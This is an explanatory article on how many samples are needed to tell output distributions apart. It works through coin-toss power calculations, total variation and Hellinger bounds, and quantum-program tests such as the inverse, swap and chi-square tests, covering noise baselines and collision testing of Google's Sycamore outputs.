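# How many samples tell two output distributions apart: statistical power from quantum measurement to the evaluation of AI models

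## Draws, tests and power

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. It depends on the size of the difference, how many false alarms the tester will accept, and above all the amount of data. Power matters a great deal for systems whose output varies from run to run, such as quantum computers and large language models. Each measurement of a quantum computer returns one of many possible results at random, and a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, normally picks each next piece of text by a weighted random choice. A single output rarely shows whether such a system works as it should, because sound and faulty systems can both produce good outputs and strange ones.

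A system is judged right or wrong by its output distribution, which is the probability of each possible output for a given input and settings. An observer who cannot look inside the system learns about the distribution only through draws. A draw is one output from one run (in quantum computing, a shot). How many draws does it take to notice that a distribution is wrong, has changed since last month, or differs from another one? Most of the answer can be worked out with a coin, where each toss is a draw and the output distribution is described by one number, the probability p of heads.

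### Two kinds of error

Someone claims that a coin is fair. That claim is the null hypothesis, which a test is designed to reject. The test is a rule the tester writes down before the first toss, such as "toss the coin 100 times, and reject the claim if heads come up fewer than 40 or more than 60 times."

The rule can fail by rejecting a fair coin or by passing a biased one. Most statisticians, including Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, call the first a type-I error and the second a type-II error. A fair coin gives fewer than 40 or more than 60 heads in about 3.5% of runs of 100 tosses, so the rule's false-alarm rate, the probability of a type-I error, is about 3.5%. The significance level, α, is the highest false-alarm rate the tester will accept. It is usually 5%, and this rule meets it.

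The probability of a type-II error, β, depends on how biased the coin is. The rule detects the bias of a coin with a 70% chance of heads about 98% of the time, a 60% coin about 46% of the time, and a 55% coin only about 13% of the time. These percentages are the power of the test, 1 − β. Saying that a test "has 80% power" therefore means little without stating the bias it refers to. Moving the cutoffs outwards lowers both the false-alarm rate and the power. With the coin, the only way to improve both is to toss it more times.

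Many studies report a p-value instead of stating whether the test rejects the null hypothesis. The p-value (unrelated to the coin's p) is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. A test at level α rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is α or less.

### A coin that passes may still be biased

Under the rule above, a 55% coin passes roughly seven times in eight, so a pass is very weak evidence that the coin is fair. Reading a pass as proof is a common mistake, and *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warns doctors against it. The note describes a clinical trial with 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had shown that 1,800 were needed. The trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference the researchers cared about was real. A test at the usual 5% level rejects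 about as often when there is no difference, so the trial could hardly have told the two situations apart. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

If 52 of 100 tosses land heads, the 95% confidence interval for p, the range of values that fit the result at that level, runs from about 42% to 62%. The result therefore fits both a fair coin and a coin with a 60% chance of heads.

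Computer scientists build the same caution into their definition of a test. Under the definition in *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020), a tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 when the distributions are equal, and reject with probability at least 2/3 when they are more than ε apart. For anything in between, either answer counts as correct. A finite number of draws can therefore only separate "equal" from "different by more than a stated amount", and whoever runs the test must set that amount by deciding what size of difference would matter.

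### The 1/δ² law

Once the tester has specified that amount, a short calculation gives the number of draws. The fraction of heads in n tosses of a coin varies around the true probability of heads, p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For more than a few dozen tosses of a roughly fair coin, the distribution of that fraction is close to a bell curve. Let zₓ be the point below which a share x of the area under a standard bell curve lies. The calculation needs only two values, z₀.₉₇₅ = 1.96 and z₀.₈₀ = 0.84.

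To keep false alarms at α, the test rejects when the observed fraction lies more than z₁₋α/₂ standard deviations from p on either side, which leaves α/2 in each tail. Suppose now that the true probability is p + δ. The fraction scatters around p + δ instead, with nearly the same standard deviation as long as δ is small. The test detects the shift with probability 1 − β if its upper cutoff lies z₁₋β standard deviations below p + δ. The gap δ must therefore have room for both distances:

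δ = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of draws:

n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² p(1 − p)/δ²

For a fair coin, p(1 − p) is 0.25. With α = 0.05 and 80% power, the two z-values add up to 2.80, whose square is 7.84, so the formula becomes n ≈ 1.96/δ². Detecting a shift of 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60% heads, takes about 196 draws. With that many draws, the standard deviation is just under 3.6 points and the upper cutoff is 57% heads, which the 60% coin exceeds in four out of five experiments. Detecting a shift of 5 points takes about 784 draws, and a shift of 1 point about 19,600.

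The number of draws needed grows as 1/δ² because the expected surplus of heads grows as δn, while the random scatter in the number of heads grows only as √n. For a fair coin at these error rates, the surplus has to reach 2.8 standard deviations, which happens when √n is about 1.4/δ. Detecting a shift ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many draws.

Stricter error rates add relatively few tosses by comparison. For the 5-point shift, raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the count from 784 to about 1,050. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% instead slightly more than doubles the original 784. The starting probability also matters, because scatter is largest at p = 0.5. If a coin initially lands heads 10% of the time, detecting a 5-point rise takes only around 300 tosses.

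### What the tester already knows

The discussion so far assumes that the tester knows the reference distribution exactly, as with a fair coin, where p = 0.5. Testers often know less than this, and sometimes more, which changes the number of samples they need.

Sometimes the tester knows both candidate distributions. For example, the tester may have to decide whether a series of tosses came from a fair coin or from one with a 60% chance of heads. The best procedure is the likelihood-ratio test, which divides the probability of the observed draws under one distribution by their probability under the other and compares the result with a threshold. For these two coins, that means counting heads and comparing the count with a cutoff. Since the only alternative to the fair coin favors heads, the whole 5% false-alarm probability goes in one tail, z₀.₉₅ = 1.64 replaces 1.96, and about 155 tosses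 are enough.

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the draws fit one fully known reference distribution, without specifying a particular alternative. The fair-coin test, which needed 196 draws to detect a 10-point shift, was a goodness-of-fit test. The literature uses several names for this problem. *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions* (2019) treats "goodness-of-fit", "identity" and "one-sample" testing as the same problem.

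In a two-sample test, both distributions are unknown. For example, a tester has two coins and wants to know whether they have the same probability of heads, p. Canonne calls this closeness testing. Both fractions of heads vary from sample to sample, so the variance of their difference is 2p(1 − p)/n, and the required number of tosses per coin doubles. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two roughly fair coins takes about 392 tosses of each coin, or 784 in all. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 1,570 tosses of each.

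Old records can reduce the number of new tosses needed. If the tester already has ten times as many tosses of the reference coin as of the new one, the factor of two falls to 1.1, and the new coin needs almost as few tosses as in a goodness-of-fit test. Not knowing the reference distribution therefore adds only moderately to the sample size for a coin. It adds more when a system has very many possible outputs, because the sample size for a two-sample test grows faster with the number of outputs than the sample size for a goodness-of-fit test.

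### The 1/p law

Some faults can be proved by a single draw. Suppose the maker of a coin guarantees that it never lands on its edge. One edge landing refutes the guarantee, and a coin that meets it can never cause a false alarm. The only possible error is type II, where the coin has a probability p of landing on its edge on each toss but doesn't do so during the test.

The probability that n tosses pass without an edge landing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the test to miss the fault with probability at most β, this must be no larger than β, and taking logarithms gives

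n ≥ ln(β)/ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the requirement becomes n ≈ ln(1/β)/p. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one edge landing, β is 0.05 and ln(20) is 2.996, so the tester needs about 3/p tosses. If the coin lands on its edge once in 1,000 tosses, that is about 3,000 tosses. An 80% chance requires about 1.6/p tosses, and a 99% chance about 4.6/p.

The same calculation in reverse gives the "rule of three". If an event never occurs in n draws, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. A coin that never lands on its edge in 300 tosses could therefore still do so about once in every 100. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had begun to report operations with no complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30.

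The table compares the two laws for faults of the same size. The fault is a shift in the probability of heads in the fair-coin column, and the probability of an event that should never happen in the other columns.

| Size of the fault | Shift in a fair coin, 80% power | "Never" event, 80% power | "Never" event, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 16 | 29 |
| 5% | 784 | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 19,600 | 161 | 299 |
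| 0.1% | 1,960,000 | 1,609 | 2,995 |

At a tenth of a percent, the difference is more than a thousandfold. But the smaller count is enough only if the maker claims that the coin never lands on its edge. If the maker instead admits to one edge landing in 1,000 tosses, and the worry is that the true rate is two in 1,000, a single edge landing would not disprove that claim. The tester would have to compare frequencies again, which takes roughly 10,000 tosses instead of 1,609.

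### Total variation distance

Two coins differ only in their probability of heads, but most systems have many possible outputs. The usual measure of how far apart two distributions are is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, where an event is any set of possible outputs. It equals half the sum, over all outputs, of the absolute differences in probability, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no output in common. It is 0.1 between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

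Total variation distance is appealing because it limits every test at once. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bound on the distance also bounds the change in the result of any test that might distinguish the two distributions, including a score on a fixed evaluation. If two systems are 0.01 apart, the rate of "yes" answers to any yes-or-no question about a single output differs between them by at most one percentage point.

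Two pairs of distributions can have the same total variation distance but need very different numbers of draws to tell apart, as the table shows. A fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart, and so are a coin that never lands on its edge and one that does so once in 100 tosses. At 80% power, telling the first pair apart takes 19,600 draws, while the second takes 161.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) collects the standard results that explain the gap. When the tester knows both candidate distributions, the smallest achievable sum of the two error probabilities is exactly 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of whole samples of n draws. How fast that distance grows with n depends on the Hellinger divergence, which is the sum over all outputs of the squared difference between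 the square roots of the two probabilities. For fixed error rates, the number of draws needed is 1 divided by this divergence, up to a constant factor. The divergence is at least the square of the total variation distance for a single draw (TV) and at most twice TV, so the number of draws needed lies between 1/TV and 1/TV², up to constant factors.

The coin examples fall at both ends of that range. For a fair coin and one shifted by δ, the Hellinger divergence is about δ², which gives the 1/δ² law. For an event with probability 0 under one distribution and p under the other, it is about p, which gives the 1/p law. The same amount of difference therefore takes fewer samples to detect when it falls on outputs that one distribution almost never produces than when it is spread over common outputs.

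### The readout

A test usually uses only some feature of an output, the readout, and ignores the rest. The choice of readout matters even for a coin, and the result of the largest coin-tossing experiment on record depended on it. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, collected 350,757 flips by 48 people to test a physical model of coin tossing. According to the model, a tossed coin wobbles, so it spends slightly more time in the air with its starting side up and lands on that side about 51% of the time.

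The coins landed heads 175,421 times, or 50.01%, which is no evidence of a bias toward heads. But they landed on the side they started on 178,079 times, or 50.77%, which is overwhelming evidence of a same-side bias. By the 1/δ² law, detecting a shift of 0.77 points at 80% power takes about 33,000 flips, so the experiment had about ten times as many as it needed. Counting only heads and tails would not have revealed this bias with any number of flips, because the bias toward heads in flips that start heads-up cancels the bias toward tails in flips that start tails-up. The statistician Karl Pearson flipped a coin 24,000 times in the 19th century, but his results can't be used to test for same-side bias because nobody recorded which side faced up at the start.

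The theorem behind this is the data processing inequality. As Canonne states it, applying any function, even a randomised one, to the outputs of two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them. A readout is such a function, so at best it preserves the whole difference, as the same-side score did, and at worst it erases it. A poor readout can do more harm to a test than any shortage of draws. In quantum computing, the experimenter's first choice is how to measure.

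### Independent draws

Both laws assume that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. The standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n) in the 1/δ² law depends on this assumption, as does the factor (1 − p)ⁿ in the 1/p law. When the assumption fails, n overstates the evidence. For example, a tester who records each of n tosses twice has 2n entries but only n independent draws.

Real coin flips also violate the assumption that draws are independent and identically distributed, but more mildly. In the experiment by Bartoš and colleagues, one person's flips landed on the starting side 48.7% of the time and another's 60.1%. The bias also shrank as people practised. Treating all the flips as independent and identically distributed gave a 95% interval for the same-side probability of 50.60% to 50.94%. Allowing for differences between people widened it to 50.50% to 51.47%, nearly three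 times as wide and about what one would expect from an eighth as many independent flips. The second analysis still found a bias, but the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the hypothesis of a bias predicted the data than the hypothesis of none, fell from about 10¹⁷ to 2,359.

For a question about people in general, 7,000 more flips by the same person are less informative than 7,000 flips by somebody new. The 1/p law has the same weakness. If landing on edge depends on how a person throws, 3,000 tosses by one person without an edge landing are little evidence about what would happen when others toss the coin. Repeated attempts by an AI system at the same benchmark task are also limited in this way, because they share the difficulty of that task.

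## A one-qubit program with a small bug

The simplest quantum program with a random output applies one operation to one qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, and measures it. The result is 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin flip. A small error in the operation can bias the result slightly. The tester can count zeros and ones over many shots or choose a different measurement. The choice of measurement affects how many shots the test needs and, for some faults, whether the test can detect them at all.

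### What one run reveals

A qubit's state is described by two numbers, a and b, called amplitudes. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, and the squares of their sizes add up to 1. A measurement in the standard basis, the ordinary readout of a quantum computer, returns 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Programs change the amplitudes with operations called gates. The Hadamard gate turns the starting state (1, 0), which always reads 0, into (0.7071, 0.7071). Since 0.7071² is about 0.5, the readout is now equally likely to be 0 or 1.

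The amplitudes never appear in the output. As Paltenghi and Pradel explain in *A Survey on Testing and Analysis of Quantum Software* (2024), a measurement collapses the qubit to the measured value, so measuring it again gives the same result. The no-cloning theorem also rules out copying the state beforehand. Each run therefore yields one bit, and the tester has to prepare the state again for each run.

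The gap widens with more qubits, because n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes but measuring them returns only n bits. Tomography, which reconstructs a whole state from measurements in several bases, must estimate 3 numbers for one qubit and 1,023 for five (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026, *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing*).

Huang and Martonosi (2019) proposed "statistical assertions", which stop a program at a chosen point, measure the qubits and compare the counts with what the programmer expects. The programmer can assert that a variable has one fixed value, that it is spread evenly over all values, or that two variables are entangled, so that their results depend on each other. The assertions use the chi-square test, which squares the difference between the observed and expected counts for each outcome, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the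 results. The test rejects the null hypothesis when this sum is too large.

In one example, Huang and Martonosi checked for entanglement with only 16 runs. The correct program gave a p-value of 0.0005, and a version with a wrongly connected control qubit gave 0.121. The null hypothesis is that the variables are independent, so the test should reject it for the correct program, and the bug appears as a failure to reject. After 16 runs, the test could also fail to reject for a correct program with weak entanglement, whereas for the other two assertions, too few runs can let a bug pass.

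### The faulty gate

*On the Feasibility of Quantum Unit Testing* (Miranskyy, Campos and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a Hadamard gate with slightly wrong entries, 0.7066 and 0.7076 instead of 0.7071. The error changes the output from 50% zeros and 50% ones to about 49.9% zeros and 50.1% ones, a shift of about 0.075 percentage points before rounding.

Each test was run 200 times on the faulty gate and 200 times on a correct one, without device noise. The runs used 100,000 shots, a number from a recent study, and were then repeated with 10 million. The chi-square test counts zeros and ones. The swap and inverse tests add gates to the program so that a correct program always gives the same output. The statevector test takes no shots, because it calculates the amplitudes on an ordinary computer and compares them with the expected ones.

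| Test | Faults caught, 10⁵ shots | False alarms, 10⁵ shots | Faults caught, 10⁷ shots | False alarms, 10⁷ shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, 5% level | 79 | 73 | 200 | 80 |
| Chi-square, 1% level | 20 | 18 | 197 | 11 |
| Swap | 5 | 0 | 191 | 0 |
| Inverse | 9 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Statevector (no shots) | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

With 100,000 shots, the chi-square test was close to useless. It flagged the faulty gate 79 times and the correct gate 73 times. Low power is expected at that sample size because the fraction of ones has a standard deviation of 0.16 points, about twice the shift. By the 1/δ² law, 80% power requires about 3.5 million shots. Qiskit, IBM's widely used programming framework, takes 1,024 shots by default, which is enough to detect a shift of about 4.4 points with the same power.

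The false alarms are harder to explain. A test at the 5% level should raise about 10 in 200, whatever the number of shots, but this one raised 73 and 80. The only reason Miranskyy and colleagues give is that statistical tests are prone to such errors. A version that replaced the chi-square approximation with 1,000 simulated samples still raised 57 false alarms at 100,000 shots, so the approximation is not the cause.

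Repeated testing may have caused the extra false alarms. In the larger part of their study, Miranskyy and colleagues search for the smallest number of shots at which the p-value falls below 0.05, and each test of the growing sample is another chance of a false alarm. Nine independent tests would give a false alarm 37% of the time at the 5% level and 8.6% of the time at the 1% level, close to the 36.5% and 9% observed at 100,000 shots. The match is suggestive, but the paper does not report that the figures in the table came from such a search. Whatever the cause, a single chi-square test at the 5% level with 10 million shots would have caught nearly every fault, with about 10 false alarms instead of 80.

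### The inverse and swap tests

The inverse test works because every quantum gate can be undone. The tester runs the program, adds gates that would turn the expected state back into all zeros, and measures every qubit. If any qubit reads 1 in any shot, the program fails the test. In the Hadamard example, the added gate is a correct Hadamard, because a Hadamard is its own inverse. The tester must derive the added gates from the expected state, because inverting the program itself would cancel its bugs too.

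The probability that all qubits read 0 equals the fidelity, F, which measures how close two states are. To calculate F for two states with definite amplitudes, one multiplies each amplitude of one state by the complex conjugate of the matching amplitude of the other, adds the products and squares the magnitude of the sum. Fidelity is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a suitable measurement can always tell apart. A correct program on a perfect machine therefore never fails the inverse test, and a faulty program fails with probability p = 1 − F on each shot, so the 1/p law applies.

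For the faulty Hadamard, 1 − F is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure in 1.8 million shots. The law therefore predicts about 11 detections out of 200 with 100,000 shots and about 199 out of 200 with 10 million. The experiment gave 9 and 200.

The swap test avoids undoing anything. It needs a second set of qubits that holds the expected state, and one extra qubit:

1. A Hadamard gate puts the extra qubit into an equal mix of 0 and 1.
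2. A controlled swap exchanges the two states if the extra qubit is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0.
3. A second Hadamard acts on the extra qubit, and the tester measures it. A 1 in any shot fails the program.

If the two states are identical, swapping them changes nothing, so the second Hadamard undoes the first and the extra qubit always reads 0. If the states have fidelity F, the extra qubit reads 1 with probability (1 − F)/2. This is half the failure rate of the inverse test, so the swap test needs about twice as many shots. The swap test also needs 2n + 1 qubits for an n-qubit program. The inverse test needs only n, but its circuit is about twice as deep, meaning that about twice as many gates run in sequence.

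### Why both readouts need millions of shots

The inverse test looks as if it should be far cheaper than counting, because it turns a small bias into an event that should never happen. For this bug it is hardly cheaper at all. The faulty gate turns the state by a small angle ε, from (cos 45°, sin 45°) to (cos(45° + ε), sin(45° + ε)). With ε in radians, the probability of a 0 in the standard basis and the fidelity become

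P(0) = ½(1 − sin 2ε) ≈ ½ − ε

F = cos² ε ≈ 1 − ε²

The standard readout must detect a shift of ε in a common outcome, which takes about 3.2/ε² shots at a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power. The inverse test must detect an event with probability ε², which takes ln(20)/ε², or about 3.0/ε², shots at the same power. Here ε is about 0.00075, so the counts are roughly 5.9 million and 5.4 million. The "impossible" event is so rare that waiting for it takes almost as many shots as measuring the bias. The inverse test still has a clear advantage on a perfect machine, because a single 1 proves the program wrong.

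### The Chernoff bound

A cleverer measurement cannot reduce these numbers much, and the Chernoff bound shows why. In its classical form, it concerns a tester who knows both candidate distributions, p and q, and uses the best possible test. After n draws, the probability of error falls roughly as e⁻ⁿᶜ, where

C = −ln min Σ pˢq¹⁻ˢ

The sum runs over all outcomes, and the minimum is over values of s between 0 and 1. If p and q are identical, the sum is 1 and C is zero, so more draws do not help. The less the distributions overlap, the smaller the sum and the faster the error falls. For a fair coin and one whose probability of heads is shifted by ε, C is about ε²/2.

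The quantum version replaces the two lists of probabilities with two density matrices, ρ and σ. A density matrix describes a quantum state together with any randomness in its preparation. The exponent becomes

ξ = −ln min Tr(ρˢσ¹⁻ˢ)

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This bound covers every possible measurement, including measurements on all n copies of the state at once. If at least one state is pure, meaning that its preparation involves no randomness, the minimum is simply the fidelity. The error then falls as Fⁿ, and the number of shots for an error probability Pₑ is

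N ≈ ln(Pₑ)/ln(F)

The inverse test reaches this limit. For the faulty Hadamard, the quantum exponent is ε², twice the exponent for counting zeros and ones, so at very low error rates the best possible measurement would halve the number of shots. At a 5% error rate, the reduction is much smaller, as the figures above show.

When F is close to 1, the formula from Miranskyy and colleagues gives N as about ln(1/Pₑ)/(1 − F), so halving the infidelity, 1 − F, doubles the number of shots. This is slower than the exponential growth they describe as the faulty state approaches the correct one.

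### Shot budgets

A programmer rarely knows in advance how large a bug will be, so Miranskyy (2025), in *The Cost of Certainty*, starts from the lowest fidelity the programmer would accept. If that fidelity is 0.999 and the error probability is 1%, the inverse test needs about 4,603 shots and the swap test about 9,208. For a chi-square test on a program with 16 possible outcomes, he gives a range of 1.12 × 10⁴ to 7.18 × 10⁸ shots.

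The upper end of that range is far too high. The chi-square test needs λ/w² shots, where λ depends on the error rates and the number of outcomes and is 44.9 here. The quantity w² = Σ(p − q)²/q measures how far the actual probabilities p are from the expected ones q. Miranskyy gets his upper figure by assuming a measurement that makes the overlap of the two distributions, Σ√(pq), as small as the fidelity F allows, which is √F. He then uses a very weak inequality, w² ≥ ¼(1 − √F)², which allows w² to be as small as 6 × 10⁻⁸.

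Standard inequalities give a much better limit:

χ² ≥ KL ≥ 2(1 − Σ√(pq))

Here χ² is the same quantity as w², and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over draws from p. With Σ√(pq) = √F, w² must be at least 0.001, so the chi-square test needs at most about 4.5 × 10⁴ shots, roughly 16,000 times fewer than the published figure.

With a well-chosen measurement, the chi-square test needs roughly 2.4 to 10 times as many shots as the inverse test, partly because there are 16 outcomes. With only two outcomes, λ falls to 24 and the lower end of the chi-square test's range falls to about 6,000 shots. With a badly chosen measurement, the number of shots it needs has no upper limit.

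Testing a program's parts separately can take many more shots than testing the whole program. In the worst case, the errors of successive parts add up as angles. Each of k equal parts may then use only 1/k of the allowed angle, which cuts its permitted infidelity by a factor of k² and raises its shot count by the same factor. For a whole-program fidelity of 0.99 and a 5% error probability, Miranskyy calculates that three parts sharing the angle in the ratio 1:2:3 need about 11,000, 2,700 and 1,200 shots. With 10,000 equal parts, each would need about 3 × 10¹⁰ shots.

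### 1.8 million faulty circuits

To see how the tests do on other bugs, Miranskyy and colleagues generated 1,796,880 faulty circuits from 10,000 random circuits and 85 circuits in a benchmark library, none with more than five qubits. They made each faulty circuit by replacing, deleting or adding one gate, or by inserting a one-degree rotation, and ran every test on it 100 times.

Most of these faults were much easier to find than the faulty Hadamard. On the library circuits, the median number of shots needed to detect a fault was 2 for the inverse test, 5 for the swap test and about 1,900 for the chi-square test, and the tests detected 98%, 96% and 86% of the faults, respectively. On the random circuits, the medians were 3, 9 and 600 to 700 shots, and the tests detected 90%, 82% and 56% of the faults.

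These figures favor the inverse test somewhat. The study capped the shots for every test at twice the number that theory predicts for the inverse test, so slower tests often ran out of shots. The medians also leave out the faults that a test missed. Because every circuit contained a fault, the study could not measure false alarms. Some faults would in theory take more than 10¹⁵ shots to detect.

The statevector test found every fault, but this was almost guaranteed because the study had discarded all changes that left the calculated state the same. The test's drawback is that the list of amplitudes doubles with each added qubit. Huang and Martonosi put it at about a quadrillion numbers for 50 qubits. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Measurement Enough?*, recommend measurement for simple checks, such as whether a particular output value occurs, and state vectors for judging a program's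 behavior more fully.

The gap between 2 shots and 1,900 is much wider than the factor of 2.4 to 10 for a well-chosen measurement, probably because the standard basis is a poor choice for many of these faults.

### A fault that no amount of counting reveals

Suppose the program produces (0.7071, −0.7071) instead of (0.7071, 0.7071), so that only the sign of the second amplitude is wrong. The standard readout depends on the squares of the amplitudes, so both states give 0 and 1 with probability ½ each. Paltenghi and Pradel use this pair to show that a correct output distribution does not guarantee a correct state. The total variation distance between the two output distributions is zero, so a chi-square test rejects the faulty program exactly as often as the correct one for any number of shots.

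The fidelity between the two states is also zero, so the inverse test detects the fault on the first shot. After the added Hadamard, measuring the correct state always gives 0 and measuring the faulty one always gives 1.

Errors like this are called phase errors because they change an amplitude's phase, which is its angle as a complex number. Most are less extreme than a flipped sign. If the second amplitude has the right size but its phase is off by one degree, the standard readout is still exactly 50/50. The fidelity is about 0.99992, and the inverse test detects the error with 95% probability in about 39,000 shots. Measuring in another basis can also reveal phase errors, but the tester has to guess which kind of error to look for when choosing the basis. With the inverse test, the tester doesn't have to guess, because any departure from the expected state lowers the fidelity.

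Phase errors are common in practice. Hassan and Kaabouch (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Neuro-Fuzzy Framework for Quantum Error Attribution*, found that 40% of the bugs they injected into circuits left the ideal standard-basis output unchanged. If a similar share holds for the random circuits of Miranskyy and colleagues, it would explain much of why the chi-square test's detection rate was only 56%. *An experience-based classification of quantum bugs in quantum software* (2025) lists phase problems repeatedly and has a separate entry for measuring in the wrong basis.

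The quantum Fourier transform shows how a check can miss phase errors. It stores an integer in the phases of its output, so a standard measurement gives every value with equal probability, whichever integer went in. Huang and Martonosi feed in the number 5 and assert that the output is evenly spread, but this assertion would also pass if the input were 6. Their test program then applies the inverse transform and asserts that the 5 has come back. This second check depends on the phases, although a matching mistake in the inverse transform could still hide a bug. *A Black-box Testing Framework for Oracle Quantum Programs* (2025) also applies an inverse step before measurement to check output phases, because direct measurement cannot check them.

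### Noise and baselines

All these shot counts assume a perfect machine. On real hardware, qubits lose their state over time, gates are slightly inaccurate, neighboring qubits disturb each other, and the readout mislabels some results. A correct program sometimes fails the inverse test, so a single 1 no longer proves that the program has a bug.

Miranskyy proposes first measuring the noise with a control circuit that should return all zeros and has about the same depth and layout as the real test. The control's share of all-zero results is the baseline, and the program fails if its share is significantly lower. This is again a comparison of frequencies, so the 1/δ² law applies. If the baseline is 99.1% and a faulty program returns all zeros 99.0% of the time, holding both error rates to 1% takes about 200,000 shots, even when the baseline is known exactly. On a perfect machine, 458 shots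 would be enough for a fidelity of 0.99. If the tester has to estimate the baseline from an equal number of control shots, the test takes about 400,000 shots of each circuit.

Noise can also change which readout is better. Suppose random errors give the wrong value in 1% of measurements of the faulty Hadamard. In the inverse test, the bug adds only ε², or 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, to the 1% failure rate, and detecting that with 80% power takes around 200 billion shots. In the standard basis, the shift is still almost ε, so fewer than 4 million shots are enough, and the inverse test needs more than 50,000 times as many.

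That calculation assumes that readout errors affect zeros and ones equally, or that the baseline accounts for the difference. A readout that mislabels 1.2% of ones but only 1.0% of zeros shifts a 50/50 output by 0.1 percentage points, more than the bug does. Taking more shots would only strengthen the evidence for a difference that the program did not cause.

Some methods therefore look only for faults much larger than the noise. In *Distinguishing Quantum Software Bugs from Hardware Noise*, Virani, Devraj and colleagues (2025) assume that noise spreads out the results while a bug changes which outcomes are most common. Above a certain noise level, even a correct program's most common outcomes no longer stand out, and the method can't tell a bug from noise. It also treats outcomes as equally common if their probabilities are within 5% of the highest, so it would pass the faulty Hadamard even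 on a machine without noise.

Hassan and Kaabouch measured how far noise moves the output of correct circuits on two IBM processors. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σ√(pq), between the measured and ideal distributions. In 95 correctly executed circuits it never exceeded 0.057, except for one value of 0.246 from a machine that was reporting maintenance at the time. Their method automatically labels a circuit faulty if the distance exceeds 3.5 times 0.057, or about 0.2, and leaves smaller deviations to a trained classifier. For a program whose ideal output is 50/50, the distance reaches that threshold only when the measured split is about 97 to 3.

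Baselines also go out of date. Hassan and Kaabouch cite measurements in which the time a qubit holds its energy varied two- to threefold within hours. Most research on testing quantum software doesn't account for such changes because it ignores noise. *Noise-Awareness in Quantum Software Testing* (Yousuf, Sofi and Majid, 2026) classified 61 papers and found that 47 did not deal with noise. Only 11 reported results from real hardware or a noisy simulator, and about one in six reported a formal statistical test.

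*Noise-Aware Testing of NISQ Quantum Programs* (2026) is one of the exceptions ("NISQ" refers to today's noisy, medium-sized quantum machines). It presents a test with a controlled false-alarm rate and checks that rate on 9,000 correct runs across 1,800 separate calibration periods. The rate stayed close to its nominal level only when there were at least about 16 shots per observed outcome. Confirming a very low rate also takes many runs. At a nominal 0.1%, 9,000 correct runs should produce only nine false alarms, and the resulting interval for the true rate was 0.04% to 0.18%.

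## A quantum processor with quadrillions of possible outputs

Tests that compare counts, like the noise-aware test above, need each outcome to turn up several times. A processor with 53 qubits has 2⁵³ possible outputs, about 9 quadrillion, and its users may never see the same one twice. In 2019 Google ran such a processor, Sycamore, on random circuit sampling. The processor applies a sequence of randomly chosen gates, and each measurement returns a string of 53 zeros and ones. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) recounts the Google team's claim that Sycamore did in about 200 seconds what would take a supercomputer roughly 10,000 years.

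The team drew about three million strings from each of ten circuits. If all strings were nearly equally likely, the chance of any repeat among three million draws would be about 1 in 2,000, so a histogram of the results has millions of bars, each with a count of one. The team still had to show that the strings did not come from a random-number generator, and the number of draws needed for this depends almost entirely on what the tester knows about the circuit.

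### Counting collisions

A tester who knows only a device's possible outputs can still look for repeats. If all k outputs are equally likely, two draws match with probability 1/k. Every other distribution on the same outputs has a higher match probability, so an excess of matches, called collisions, is evidence against uniformity.

Suppose a faulty random-number generator produces only half of the k strings, each equally often, and nobody knows which half. Two draws match with probability 2/k, rather than 1/k for a sound generator. Since m draws form about m²/2 pairs, the tester expects about m²/(2k) collisions from the sound generator and m²/k from the faulty one. The number of pairs also explains the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are likely to include two with the same birthday because they form 253 pairs. With far fewer than √k draws, which is about 95 million for k = 2⁵³, both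 expected counts are close to zero, and either generator will probably produce no repeated strings.

With √k draws, the tester expects ½ a collision from the sound generator and 1 from the faulty one, too few to tell them apart reliably. Reaching a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power requires a little over four times as many draws, about 400 million. The tester then expects 9 collisions from the sound generator and 18 from the faulty one, and rejects uniformity at 15 or more. Sycamore produced about a million strings in 200 seconds, so it would need about 22 hours to produce 400 million.

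A tester who knows which half the faulty generator uses needs only five draws, because a sound generator has only a 1 in 32 chance of putting all five in that half. Knowing the half doesn't change the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is ½.

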